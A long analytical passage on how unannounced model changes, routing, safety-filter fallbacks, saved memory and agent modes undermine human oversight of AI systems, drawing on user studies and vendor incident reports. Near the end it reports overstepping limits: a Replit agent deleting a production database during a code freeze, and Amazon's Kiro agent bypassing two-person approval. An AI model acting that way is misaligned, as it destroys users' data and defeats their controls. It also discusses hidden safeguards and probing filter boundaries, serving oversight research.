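These methods require access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model do not have. Customers can instead rewrite their prompts, or keep the old version for as long as the supplier offers it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes an enterprise search product whose prompts passed all of its developers' tests with GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. Because the old model had passed every test, these pass rates are also compatibility scores, at least for the cases in the tests. A company with a good set of tests can therefore measure compatibility before it switches, without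 knowing how the supplier changed the model.

A customer with both versions could also send only the riskiest cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this in three of their comparisons, using signals such as the new model's confidence to choose 10% of cases for the old model. The only clear net gain was 1.8 points, or about three tasks, on a test of 164 programming tasks. In the other two comparisons, the cases where the new model would have done better roughly canceled out the errors the old model avoided.

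### When compatibility stops mattering

Compatibility matters to people who trust a system selectively. In the box game, a user who accepted everything would go from earning nothing to $10 per 1,000 cases after the update, regardless of how many of the errors were new. The update would not affect a user who did all the work alone.

It also stops mattering when outputs are cheap to check. Suppose a check costs half a cent and catches every error. A user who checks all 1,000 cases earns $27 with the old version and $29 with the new one, so the update pays off immediately, with nothing to relearn. A user who relies on an outdated mental model earns $16, and would earn more by checking everything as long as a check costs less than 1.8 cents. After relearning which cases to trust, that user earns $34 without checking, so the best policy may be to check everything after an update and then gradually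 stop.

This works only if the check catches the new errors too. People tend to design checks for failures they have already seen, as the overseer of the invoice program did. A programmer who tests for the old version's typical bugs may approve code from the new version that has a different kind.

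## Whether people notice an unannounced change

Overseers can check everything after an update, and then gradually stop, only if they know about the update. Developers do not always announce updates, and an announcement may not reach the person doing the work. An overseer who has not heard about an update has to notice the change from how the system behaves.

### Two face-recognition models behind one screen

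In *What Lies Beneath*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced change of model. They had 252 online workers carry out eight searches each. For each search, a face-recognition model took a portrait from the American Civil War and returned a ranked list of similar faces from a database. The participant then looked through the list for other photographs of the same person. The software picked one of two Microsoft models at random for each search, without telling the participant which.

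The models, released in 2017 and 2021, differed a great deal. On the study's 20 portraits, the old model found an average of 54% of the correct matches, and the new one found 76%. The new model also ranked the correct matches much higher. The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search, and the new one returned 20.

From the second search on, participants judged whether the model they had just used was the same as the one before. The screen showed details of the searches, including the number of results, the time taken and the participant's own rating of the model's accuracy. Mohanty and colleagues expected people to notice the changes, partly because users of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbot Replika had complained online when those products seemed to behave differently. But only 48.87% of the 1,764 judgments were right.

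### Reporting change without detecting it

Participants reported a change 57.0% of the time when the model had changed and 61.6% of the time when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues correctly conclude that participants struggled to tell the models apart. They also describe participants as better at identifying changes than at noticing that nothing had changed, which is misleading because someone who usually answers "different" will be right about most of the real changes even if they can't detect any of them.

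Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to report it. The theory assumes that each comparison produces an impression of difference, which varies from one comparison to the next along a bell curve. The person reports a change whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Two numbers then describe their performance:

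d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real changes that the person reports, F is the share of unchanged cases in which they report a change anyway, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The sensitivity d′ is zero for someone who cannot detect changes, and 1 for someone who reports a change in 69% of changed cases and 31% of unchanged ones. The bias c is negative for someone who leans toward reporting a change.

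With H = 0.570 and F = 0.616, d′ is −0.12 and c is −0.24. Taken literally, the negative d′ means that participants did slightly worse than chance. But the difference would be only borderline significant even if all the judgments were independent, and they weren't, because each person made seven. The results are best read as showing no measurable ability to detect the change and a clear tendency to report one. The published percentages also imply that the model had changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so anyone who answered "different" every time would have been right more often than the group was.

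The design probably encouraged this bias, because participants could mistake the effect of a new portrait for a change of model. Almost every search used a new portrait, and the same model can return very different results for different portraits. The old model returned 849 faces for one portrait and four for another. Participants also judged accuracy largely by whether they found a match. Each face they accepted as a match raised their rating by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but neither model returned a correct match for four of the 20 portraits.

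Even so, participants could have done much better using the information on the screen. In the researchers' test of the models, the old model returned more than 36 faces for 15 of the 20 portraits, and the new model did so for only one. A participant who used that cutoff to guess the model would have got nearly three-quarters of the comparisons right. Nobody could have known the best cutoff in advance, but some lists were many times longer than others. Yet participants' answers showed no significant relationship to the number of results or the waiting time, much as pilots missed mode changes shown on their displays.

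Their answers did relate to their own accuracy ratings, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One passage links a larger difference in ratings to more reports of change, and another links it to fewer. The first is much more plausible.

### Responding to a change without recognizing it

Participants gave the new model an average rating of 33.6 and the old one 18.3, without knowing which was which. With the new model, they scrolled through about 12 fewer results and spent 17 seconds less on each search, and their odds of calling a face a match were 46% higher. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how they worked. Participants who believed it had changed scrolled through two more results, but did not make significantly more comparisons or take significantly more time.

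The new model improved participants' work a little. They found 62.6% of the correct matches on its lists, compared with 56.1% on the old model's. When they claimed a match, they were right about 81% of the time with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out much of the new model's advantage because it counts only the correct matches on each list. The new model's lists contained at least one correct match for 16 of the 20 portraits, compared with 12 for the old model's. Participants could only choose matches from the lists, so the silent change probably helped more than these figures suggest.

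The participants were newcomers who never learned whether their answers were right, and the model switched back and forth at random. They had no accurate understanding of the model that could become outdated. An experienced user facing one lasting change might do better. But the participants knew that the model might change and had to look for a change seven times, which is more than most overseers do. They did not improve over the seven comparisons.

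Mohanty and colleagues also studied experienced users, though under easier conditions. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits, kept diaries for two weeks while each tried both models on ten photographs. They could switch between the models with a button and knew which was new, but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and using both for 19.

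The users had conflicting theories about how the models differed. One thought the new model concentrated on facial hair, another on the eyes and the shape of the nose, and a third on hairstyles. Someone else believed it had begun to read words on the photographs. Two users felt the old model was slower, although both models took the same time and the old one returned longer lists. One user called the new model "a clear winner", while another found the old one more accurate.

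The group was small and its members chose their own photographs, so some disagreement was inevitable. But their accounts suggest that people who know about an update will invent an explanation if nobody gives them one. A user who thinks the new model reads captions may trust it more on captioned photographs for no good reason.

### When the explanations change

Some systems give reasons for their advice, and a change in those reasons could alert a user even when the advice is the same. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), online workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay their loans. Each time, an AI recommended an answer and highlighted the two features that had contributed most to its recommendation.

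After 15 cases, the researchers announced that they had updated the AI. In the next 15, everyone working on the same task received the same recommendations, but the highlighted features differed by group. One group saw the features the old model would have highlighted, in another about half the features were new, and in a third nearly all were new.

People generally reported a bigger change when more of their explanations had changed. This held mainly for those who had learned how the old model worked, as measured by three questions before the update. In the mushroom experiment, only 98 of 361 participants answered all three correctly. In one of the two loan experiments, participants who answered all three correctly rated the change about one standard deviation higher if nearly all their explanations were new than if none were, while the other participants showed no reliable difference. Knowing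 how a model works seems to help people notice when it changes, although those who learned the old patterns may just have paid more attention throughout.

Noticing the change affected people's opinions but not their decisions. In the loan experiments, trust rose when the new explanations gave reasons that fitted common sense, such as the borrower's credit score, and tended to fall when they gave reasons that did not, such as the month the loan began. But the share of recommendations that people followed did not reliably change in any of the experiments. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the new explanations came with the same recommendations.

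More worryingly, people who saw a bigger change in the explanations also thought the AI had become more accurate, though nobody had told them how often either version was right. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements. Since participants knew about the update, the experiments do not show whether changed explanations would alert people to an unannounced one.

### How quickly trust adjusts

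Even after people see a system failing, they need time to adjust. In the best-known experiments on this, by John Lee and Neville Moray, operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant. They could control it by hand or use three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous.

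Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that their model looks back only one trial, because including earlier trials did not make it fit the data any better. Looking back one trial is enough to produce a long delay, as a simplified version shows:

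D_t = φD_{t−1} + kF_t

Here D_t is how far trust has fallen below its usual level on trial t. F_t is 1 if there is a fault on that trial and 0 if not, k is the immediate loss of trust, and φ is the share of the previous loss that carries over.

Suppose a fault immediately lowers trust by k = 10 points, and a fraction φ = 0.6 of any loss carries over to the next trial (both values are invented). After a fault on a single trial, trust is 10 points below its starting level, then 6, 3.6 and 2.2 points below on the next three trials, so it is still recovering after the machine is working normally. If the fault is permanent, the loss grows from 10 points to 16, 19.6 and 21.8, and approaches 25. The operator's first loss of trust is therefore 40% of the final one. By the same logic, users would trust a worse version of an AI system too much for a while after an update, and a better version too little.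 The delay would be longer if they noticed only some of the faults.

In Lee's second experiment, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. A third experiment, with different faults, gave similar results. In the fourth, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. This could slow the discovery of a bad update, because users who still trust the system check it less, as accounts of complacency also describe.

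The exact figures deserve some caution. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replications, reports a failed 2021 attempt to replicate a related study by Muir and Moray, which also used a pasteurization task.

A recent experiment also found that people responded weakly to an AI tool's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, one, three or five of which had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who took the failure rate at face value, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, a drop of 6 cents rather than 20.

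Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. The tool also didn't change during the experiment. But the bids did not differ significantly depending on whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams. The overseer of the invoice program would not have noticed the update by tracking only the number of errors, because the update changed only which invoices went wrong.

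### What many users can detect together

A change that no individual can detect may still be obvious in data from many users. The face-recognition study shows how much data this might take. The new model's average rating was 15.3 points higher than the old one's, but the reported statistics imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need roughly

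2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (15.3 / 56.3)² ≈ 210

independent ratings of each version. One person might take months to produce that many, while a popular product could collect them in minutes.

People have to rate individual results, and somebody has to know which version produced each one. Asking users whether the system had changed would not have worked in this study, because participants said "different" more often when the model was the same. A larger survey would have given the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. An online complaint that a model "has got worse" is more like a judgment about whether the system has changed than a rating of one result.

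Faults that affect few requests are much harder to find. If a fault lowers the ratings of only one request in ten, the average falls by a tenth as much, and detecting it takes 100 times as many ratings, or about 21,000 per version. If it affects one in a hundred, detecting it takes more than two million. A company that looks only at its overall figures can therefore miss a serious problem that affects a few users.

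According to Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (2025), a bug reduced the quality of a small percentage of answers from the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model between August 5 and September 4, 2025, and its effects increased from August 29. Another bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and two other models from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug began, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

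One user's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), says that anyone using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had felt the drop in quality for weeks and that "we weren't imagining it." The bugs were real, but they affected only some requests, so a user couldn't tell whether a particular bad answer came from a bug or was an ordinary mistake.

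### Three changes to Claude Code

People made similar complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

| Dates | Change | Effect | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
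| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | The problem arose only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| April 16 to April 20 | The system prompt limited the length of replies | The quality of its code fell | The tests run before release showed no decline; one in a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

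A message in the product explained the lower reasoning effort. The bug was unannounced because it was unintended. The software was meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned to an idle session, but it kept deleting it at every later turn. The agent continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

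The bug had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by employees. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week, partly because of an experiment running only inside the company and partly because a change in how the product displayed the model's reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Many of the people best placed to investigate had been using a somewhat different product from the one customers were complaining about. Anthropic has since said that more of its employees will use exactly the same version as the public.

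The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after Anthropic's report (Willison, 2026). That is true of the complaints as a whole, but not necessarily of each one. Willison says they had gone on for two months by April 24, which would put the earliest slightly before the first of the three changes.

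### Complaints without a large cause

OpenAI investigated its programming agent, Codex, in October 2025 after a rise in complaints around the launch of a new model in September. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described producing over 300,000 lines of good code with Codex in August, then being unable to track down one persistent bug with it more than a month later. The user wanted OpenAI to restore the version from late August.

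OpenAI's overall figures and its employees' experience had shown no sign of a problem. A team spent a week investigating, sorting through more than 100 reports a day and testing many earlier versions of the software. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

It did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that made answers switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate when the software had to replace a long conversation with a summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex. Some people may have got worse results because they had started using the agent differently, and freezing the software would not have helped them.

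Complaints about speed were also hard to match with the company's data. *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, another forum post, says an update turned two-minute steps into 20-minute ones the day before a demonstration to management. Tibo reports that response times had improved overall, but that the model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits. Both accounts can be true, because an average can improve while a few tasks become much slower.

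OpenAI's investigation had missed at least one fault, so the remaining complaints may not all have come from the bias seen in the face-recognition study, in which people reported changes that had not happened. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a change in the version released on October 1, 2025, that gave programs started by Codex different settings from those on the user's own command line. The programs then fell back on other ways of working, with no obvious error message. This happened only in the released version and only on computers set up in certain ways.

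Fitch, who does not work on Codex, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release and more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. The fault cannot explain complaints from September, and the account of its effects comes from Fitch. But the report included steps for reproducing the fault and measurements of its effect on speed, and according to Fitch's timeline, the fault was fixed the next day.

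## Changes during use: routing, fallback, memory and agent modes

The faults in Claude Code and Codex came with new software and lasted for days or weeks. An AI product can also change partway through a conversation. It may send one request to a weaker model, act on a note it saved last month, or begin editing files without asking. These changes are the closest AI counterpart to the uncommanded mode transitions that surprised pilots, although users request some of them.

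| Change | What triggers it | What the user sees | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | A program's estimate of how hard the request is, or a usage limit | Sometimes the name of the model that answered | Choose a model by hand, where the product allows it |
| Fallback | A safety filter flags something the model has read | A notice, a log entry or nothing, depending on the product | Switch back by hand, though the filter may act again |
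| Memory | The system retrieves a saved note | Often only the answer | Edit or delete the note |
| Session drift | The conversation grows, or software replaces part of it with a summary | At most a gauge of how full the model's working space is | Start a new session and lose the context |
| Agent mode | Usually the user, by changing a setting or approving a plan | Usually a label near the text box | Change the setting back, though the agent's completed actions may be permanent |

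### One name for several models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that, according to AINews, decided in real time whether to answer a query quickly or process it more thoroughly. The router was meant to spare ChatGPT users a long menu of models. VentureBeat lists four versions that the router could choose from, plus an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. All were called GPT-5. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted by Willison (2025), complained that users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within one conversation.

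GPT-5's router broke on launch day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made the model seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Some users had already concluded that GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4o. They could not tell whether the model was weak or the router was failing to select a strong one. OpenAI repaired the router within a day, so anyone who had decided not to give GPT-5 hard questions was then relying on an outdated belief.

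Two other triggers were unrelated to the difficulty of the question. Conversations that users had begun with older models reopened in GPT-5, and Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from consumer accounts without any transition period. The Decoder (2025) reported that smaller versions of GPT-5 would take over when users reached their message limits and stay until the limits reset. The product then gets worse and later improves again, without the user requesting either change.

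In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman promised that ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering. Within days, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and paying users got GPT-4o back. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats this as a way to save money. The change also made ChatGPT more predictable for those users, but it weakened the answers to hard questions. Users who had learned that ChatGPT would take longer over a difficult problem had to stop expecting that.

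### When a safety filter hands over a request

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, switches models for a different reason. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen its input. If they detect certain risky topics, a less capable model answers instead.

What the user sees depends on how they reach the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps switch to another model automatically and tell the user which model handled the request. The API, through which other companies' software uses the model, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Those companies can have another model answer instead, and the response data then records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always switch and record an event in the session.

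The current rules depend on both the topic and the model the user selected. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give these destinations:

| Selected model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology with possible dangerous uses | Building the most advanced language models |
|---|---|---|---|
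| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No such fallback | No such fallback |

In the apps, the new model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so a single flagged request can affect later answers on harmless subjects. Even after the user switches back, the flagged request may trigger the filter again because it is still in the conversation. The filters also check saved memory, files, search results and material from connected services, so a user can cause a switch without typing anything about a sensitive topic.

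The rules also change. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that may fall back, but Anthropic now blocks these outright. After suspending access to Fable 5, Anthropic re-released it with added safeguards and changed filters. Mercor found that on its software engineering benchmark, the score for diagnosing faults from production data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for integration work fell by two points. An overseer who knew Fable 5 from its first release would have needed to revise their expectations much more for diagnosing faults than for integration work, though the product's name had not changed.

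### Did users see the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks?

Accounts differ on whether users were told at launch when Claude Fable 5 fell back to another model. Anthropic announced that users would be told whenever a request about cybersecurity or biology fell back to Opus 4.8, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also describes a visible notification. But *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (Hyrax, 2026), published by a software company, says that Claude Code swapped models without telling the user until Anthropic reversed the design.

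*Claude's Benchmark Problems* suggests a possible cause of the disagreement. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer. Someone watching the program might see a notice, but a company that ran it automatically and collected only the answers would not. Hyrax also appears to conflate these fallbacks with the hidden safeguard that Anthropic did reverse. A user who writes as Rentier Digital did see a notice mid-task, but apparently after the re-release, so that report does not establish what happened at launch.

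OpenAI's Codex was a clearer case of switching models without notifying the user. In February 2026, a user noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become much slower and felt different from that morning (*Ask HN*, 2026). They turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A passage in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, apparently from OpenAI, says that cybersecurity checks were rerouting some users and that the company still planned to add notifications.

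This user did better than the participants in the face-recognition study. But people have less reason to post about their experience when they feel that something has changed, check the logs and find nothing.

### What a change of model does to the work

In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The only intended difference was the safeguards, which switched 20.9% of Fable's attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through. If these fallbacks caused the whole gap, they lowered the success rate in the affected attempts by about 18 percentage points (3.7 / 0.209).

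That is much more than the 5.3 points separating Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 on the full test. Mythos may have had an unusually large advantage on the flagged tasks, or Opus may have had trouble taking over unfinished work. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each figure is based on only 89 different tasks.

An average score can also make it hard to see which model produced the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer the ones Fable refused. The score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score came from Opus. The same scoring change shifted Fable's result on the company's overall index by only 0.22 points.

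Both scores are useful. The higher one reflects what a customer receives with fallback turned on, and the lower one measures how much of that comes from the model the customer selected. Evaluators could calculate both because they had a record of the switches.

### The safeguard that gave no notice

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that left no such record. It applied to requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. The launch announcement did not mention the safeguard, but the 319-page system card did. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which says the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

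With this safeguard, Fable itself would answer, but less effectively, whereas the cybersecurity and biology safeguards handed the request to another model. The original system card explicitly ruled out rerouting, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes the safeguard as quiet rerouting. Anthropic listed three methods it could use: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or adding a small set of trained weights. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

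Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would also stop people willing to break those terms.

Researchers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, increasing the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the limits would obstruct medical research that depends on AI.

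Anthropic's reversal answered the objections about secrecy but not those about the restriction itself. On June 10 the company told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized, and by the next day it had revised the system card. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, or return a reason for refusal through the API. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

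### Why a developer might hide a safeguard

The argument for secrecy is that visible refusals also inform people trying to misuse the model. An attacker who can see which requests were caught can work out where the filter's boundary lies. To remain effective, a visible filter has to cover a wide area around the dangerous requests, so it catches many harmless ones. A hidden filter can be narrower because attackers get less help in finding its boundary.

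On this view, secrecy benefits ordinary users. The hidden safeguard was meant to affect 0.03% of traffic, while Anthropic said the visible ones triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different topics and a session can contain many requests, but the gap is large. Anthropic also said a visible filter takes longer to make robust, so secrecy let it release the model sooner. When it gave up the hidden safeguard, it warned that more harmless requests would trigger the replacement.

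The blogger Zvi opposed the policy, but in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* he accepts much of this reasoning. He thinks the hidden version was the most user-friendly way to meet Anthropic's requirements, judging only by the answers people received. He also points out that every major AI company already suppresses some outputs in ways users cannot see.

A limit that training has built into a model is fairly stable, so users can learn which tasks the model does poorly and stop relying on it for them. A safeguard that acts on some requests but not on similar ones prevents this learning, especially if users never find out when it was active.

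### Wrong scores and misplaced trust

A hidden safeguard can also mislead people who don't intend to misuse the model. Suppose an independent evaluator wants to know how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research. The safeguard lowers the score, and the evaluator concludes that the model is less capable than it is. When fallback was visible, Vals AI reported results with and without the affected tasks, but this evaluator could not do the same because they would not know which tasks were affected.

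Someone using the model for real work could make a more serious mistake. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may think it's the best the model can do and spend weeks building on it. The intervention might also affect more than its designers intended. Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, although it launched a later version.

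The 0.03% estimate is less reassuring than it seems because it is an average across all customers. If fewer than 0.1% of organizations received nearly all the weakened answers, and their use of Fable was otherwise average, the safeguard affected at least 30% of their traffic (0.03 / 0.1). If every weakened answer and 5% of ordinary answers were poor, the safeguard would account for about 0.6% of poor answers across all customers, but about 90% in the affected organizations. An organization could not tell whether it was one of those affected.

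Zvi adds that users would suspect sabotage in far more queries than the safeguard affected. He argues that worrying about sabotage in 3% of queries would do users more harm than visible fallback in 0.3% of them. His percentages are illustrative, but the reasoning fits the earlier evidence that people readily report changes that have not happened.

Anthropic's treatment of cybersecurity and biology most weakens the case for secrecy. The company considered misuse in those areas potentially catastrophic, yet it used visible safeguards there from the start and accepted the extra false alarms. It also has other ways to make probing harder. It keeps Fable traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks that span many requests, and it now charges for some blocked requests to discourage coordinated attacks. Visible safeguards limit honest users' access to the best model, but those users can see the restriction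 and plan around it.

### Memory and long sessions

Saved memory can change an agent's behavior even when the model stays the same. Suppose an overseer tells a coding agent to skip the slow tests while they work on a prototype, and the agent saves this as a general preference. Months later, it skips the same tests on software that customers use. The overseer may have worded this request exactly like earlier ones for which the agent ran every test. Deleting the saved note keeps this from happening again, but someone first has to suspect that a note caused it.

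Memory and fallback can also interact. A saved note about virology could trigger the filter when the user asks about something else. The replacement model may then benefit less from the remaining notes. In Anthropic's tests with the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. One game is weak evidence about office work, but the result suggests that overseers cannot assume a replacement model will use the same notes equally well.

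Drift within a session is more gradual. The model responds to the whole conversation it can read, so an instruction may have a different effect after two hundred messages than after two. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found it weak at carrying constraints through long sessions. An overseer who set a limit in the morning may reasonably assume that it still applies in the afternoon, and will still see the instruction if they scroll back.

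An AI system's behavior sometimes changes at a definite moment. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the software may replace earlier material with a summary. In one of Anthropic's tests, this happened at 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). OpenAI had already found that such summaries made Codex less accurate.

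A user in the GPT-5.3-Codex thread liked a small wheel that showed how full the context window was, and wanted a way to annotate the summarizing. An overseer can tell from the wheel that a summary is coming, but not whether it will leave out the instruction not to touch the customer database. Starting a new session removes the accumulated drift, but the overseer must then supply everything important again.

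### Planning, approving and letting the agent run

Coding agents also have modes in the ordinary sense. In a planning mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes without making any. In an approval mode, it asks before making edits or running commands. With auto-approval, it carries out permitted actions without asking. The user normally selects the mode, so these changes are commanded, but mode errors are still possible. A user who thinks the agent is in planning mode may type "Clean up the old records" expecting a proposal, when the agent is in auto-approval mode and may delete the records.

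Approving a plan can also change the agent's mode. The user may be thinking about whether the plan is sensible, but the same keypress lets the agent start editing. Like the pilot at Bangalore who selected a lower altitude, the user has given a command whose side effect may matter more than its main purpose.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases to find out how failures vary with an agent's autonomy. They separated cases where a person took part in each step from cases where the agent worked alone between occasional checks. All 12 types of failure they identified occurred at both levels of autonomy. But with high autonomy, some failures harmed people who had never used the agent, or involved actions nobody could reverse. In other cases, people had stopped supervising while the system still seemed to be working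 well.

Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025 during, in the agent's words, "an active code and action freeze". The freeze was evidently only an instruction that the agent could fail to follow, but the founder had reason to treat it as a mode in which deletion was impossible. In another case, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a requirement for two people to approve production changes. An AWS service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

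Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task under a different autonomy setting. The incidents make this plausible, but they are not a controlled comparison, because the model, task and user also varied. They come from databases of publicly reported cases, which cannot show how often each failure happens. The researchers checked 280 incidents outside their selection and found 23 that belonged in it, which implies that they missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 required a new category, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

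In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Each of these practices can miss a change during the task. Developers who set limits beforehand may not anticipate a different model, and a plan made with Fable 5 will not show that Opus 4.8 carried out half of it. Live monitoring gives developers the best chance of seeing the switch, but it takes the time that delegation was supposed to save. Reviewing the result will catch a problem only if the tests or the reviewer check for it. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17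 had experience with agents, so less experienced users might well find supervision harder.

### Does it matter who commands the change?

Automation researchers distinguish adaptive systems, which take over or hand back work automatically, from adaptable ones, in which a person decides when that happens. An adaptive system can help when someone is too busy to change the settings, but with an adaptable system, the person knows a change has happened because they made it.

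Parasuraman and colleagues handed tasks back to people at fixed intervals, so their experiment does not show whether people keep track better when they choose when to switch. The face-recognition studies come closer, since the diary keepers switched models themselves and the online workers did not. But the diary keepers used a labeled button, and the label may have helped them keep track as much as switching did. Neither the label nor the act of switching indicated how the models differed.

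A command therefore helps most when the person intends the change, understands its effects and still remembers making it. The driver surprised by his cruise control had set the speed himself many miles earlier. A developer who turns on auto-approval for one tedious job and forgets to turn it off is in a similar position.

Anthropic's products let the user choose between automatic and manual fallback. By default, the app switches to a weaker model and tells the user. If the user turns automatic switching off, the conversation pauses and they decide whether to revise the request or send it to the weaker model. Comparing users on the two settings would directly test whether deciding on the switch themselves improves their oversight.

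The pause has drawbacks. An agent working overnight may stop at midnight and wait until morning. Wang and colleagues note that people approve other automated recommendations without thinking. If pauses are frequent, users may start approving switches the same way and learn little from them.

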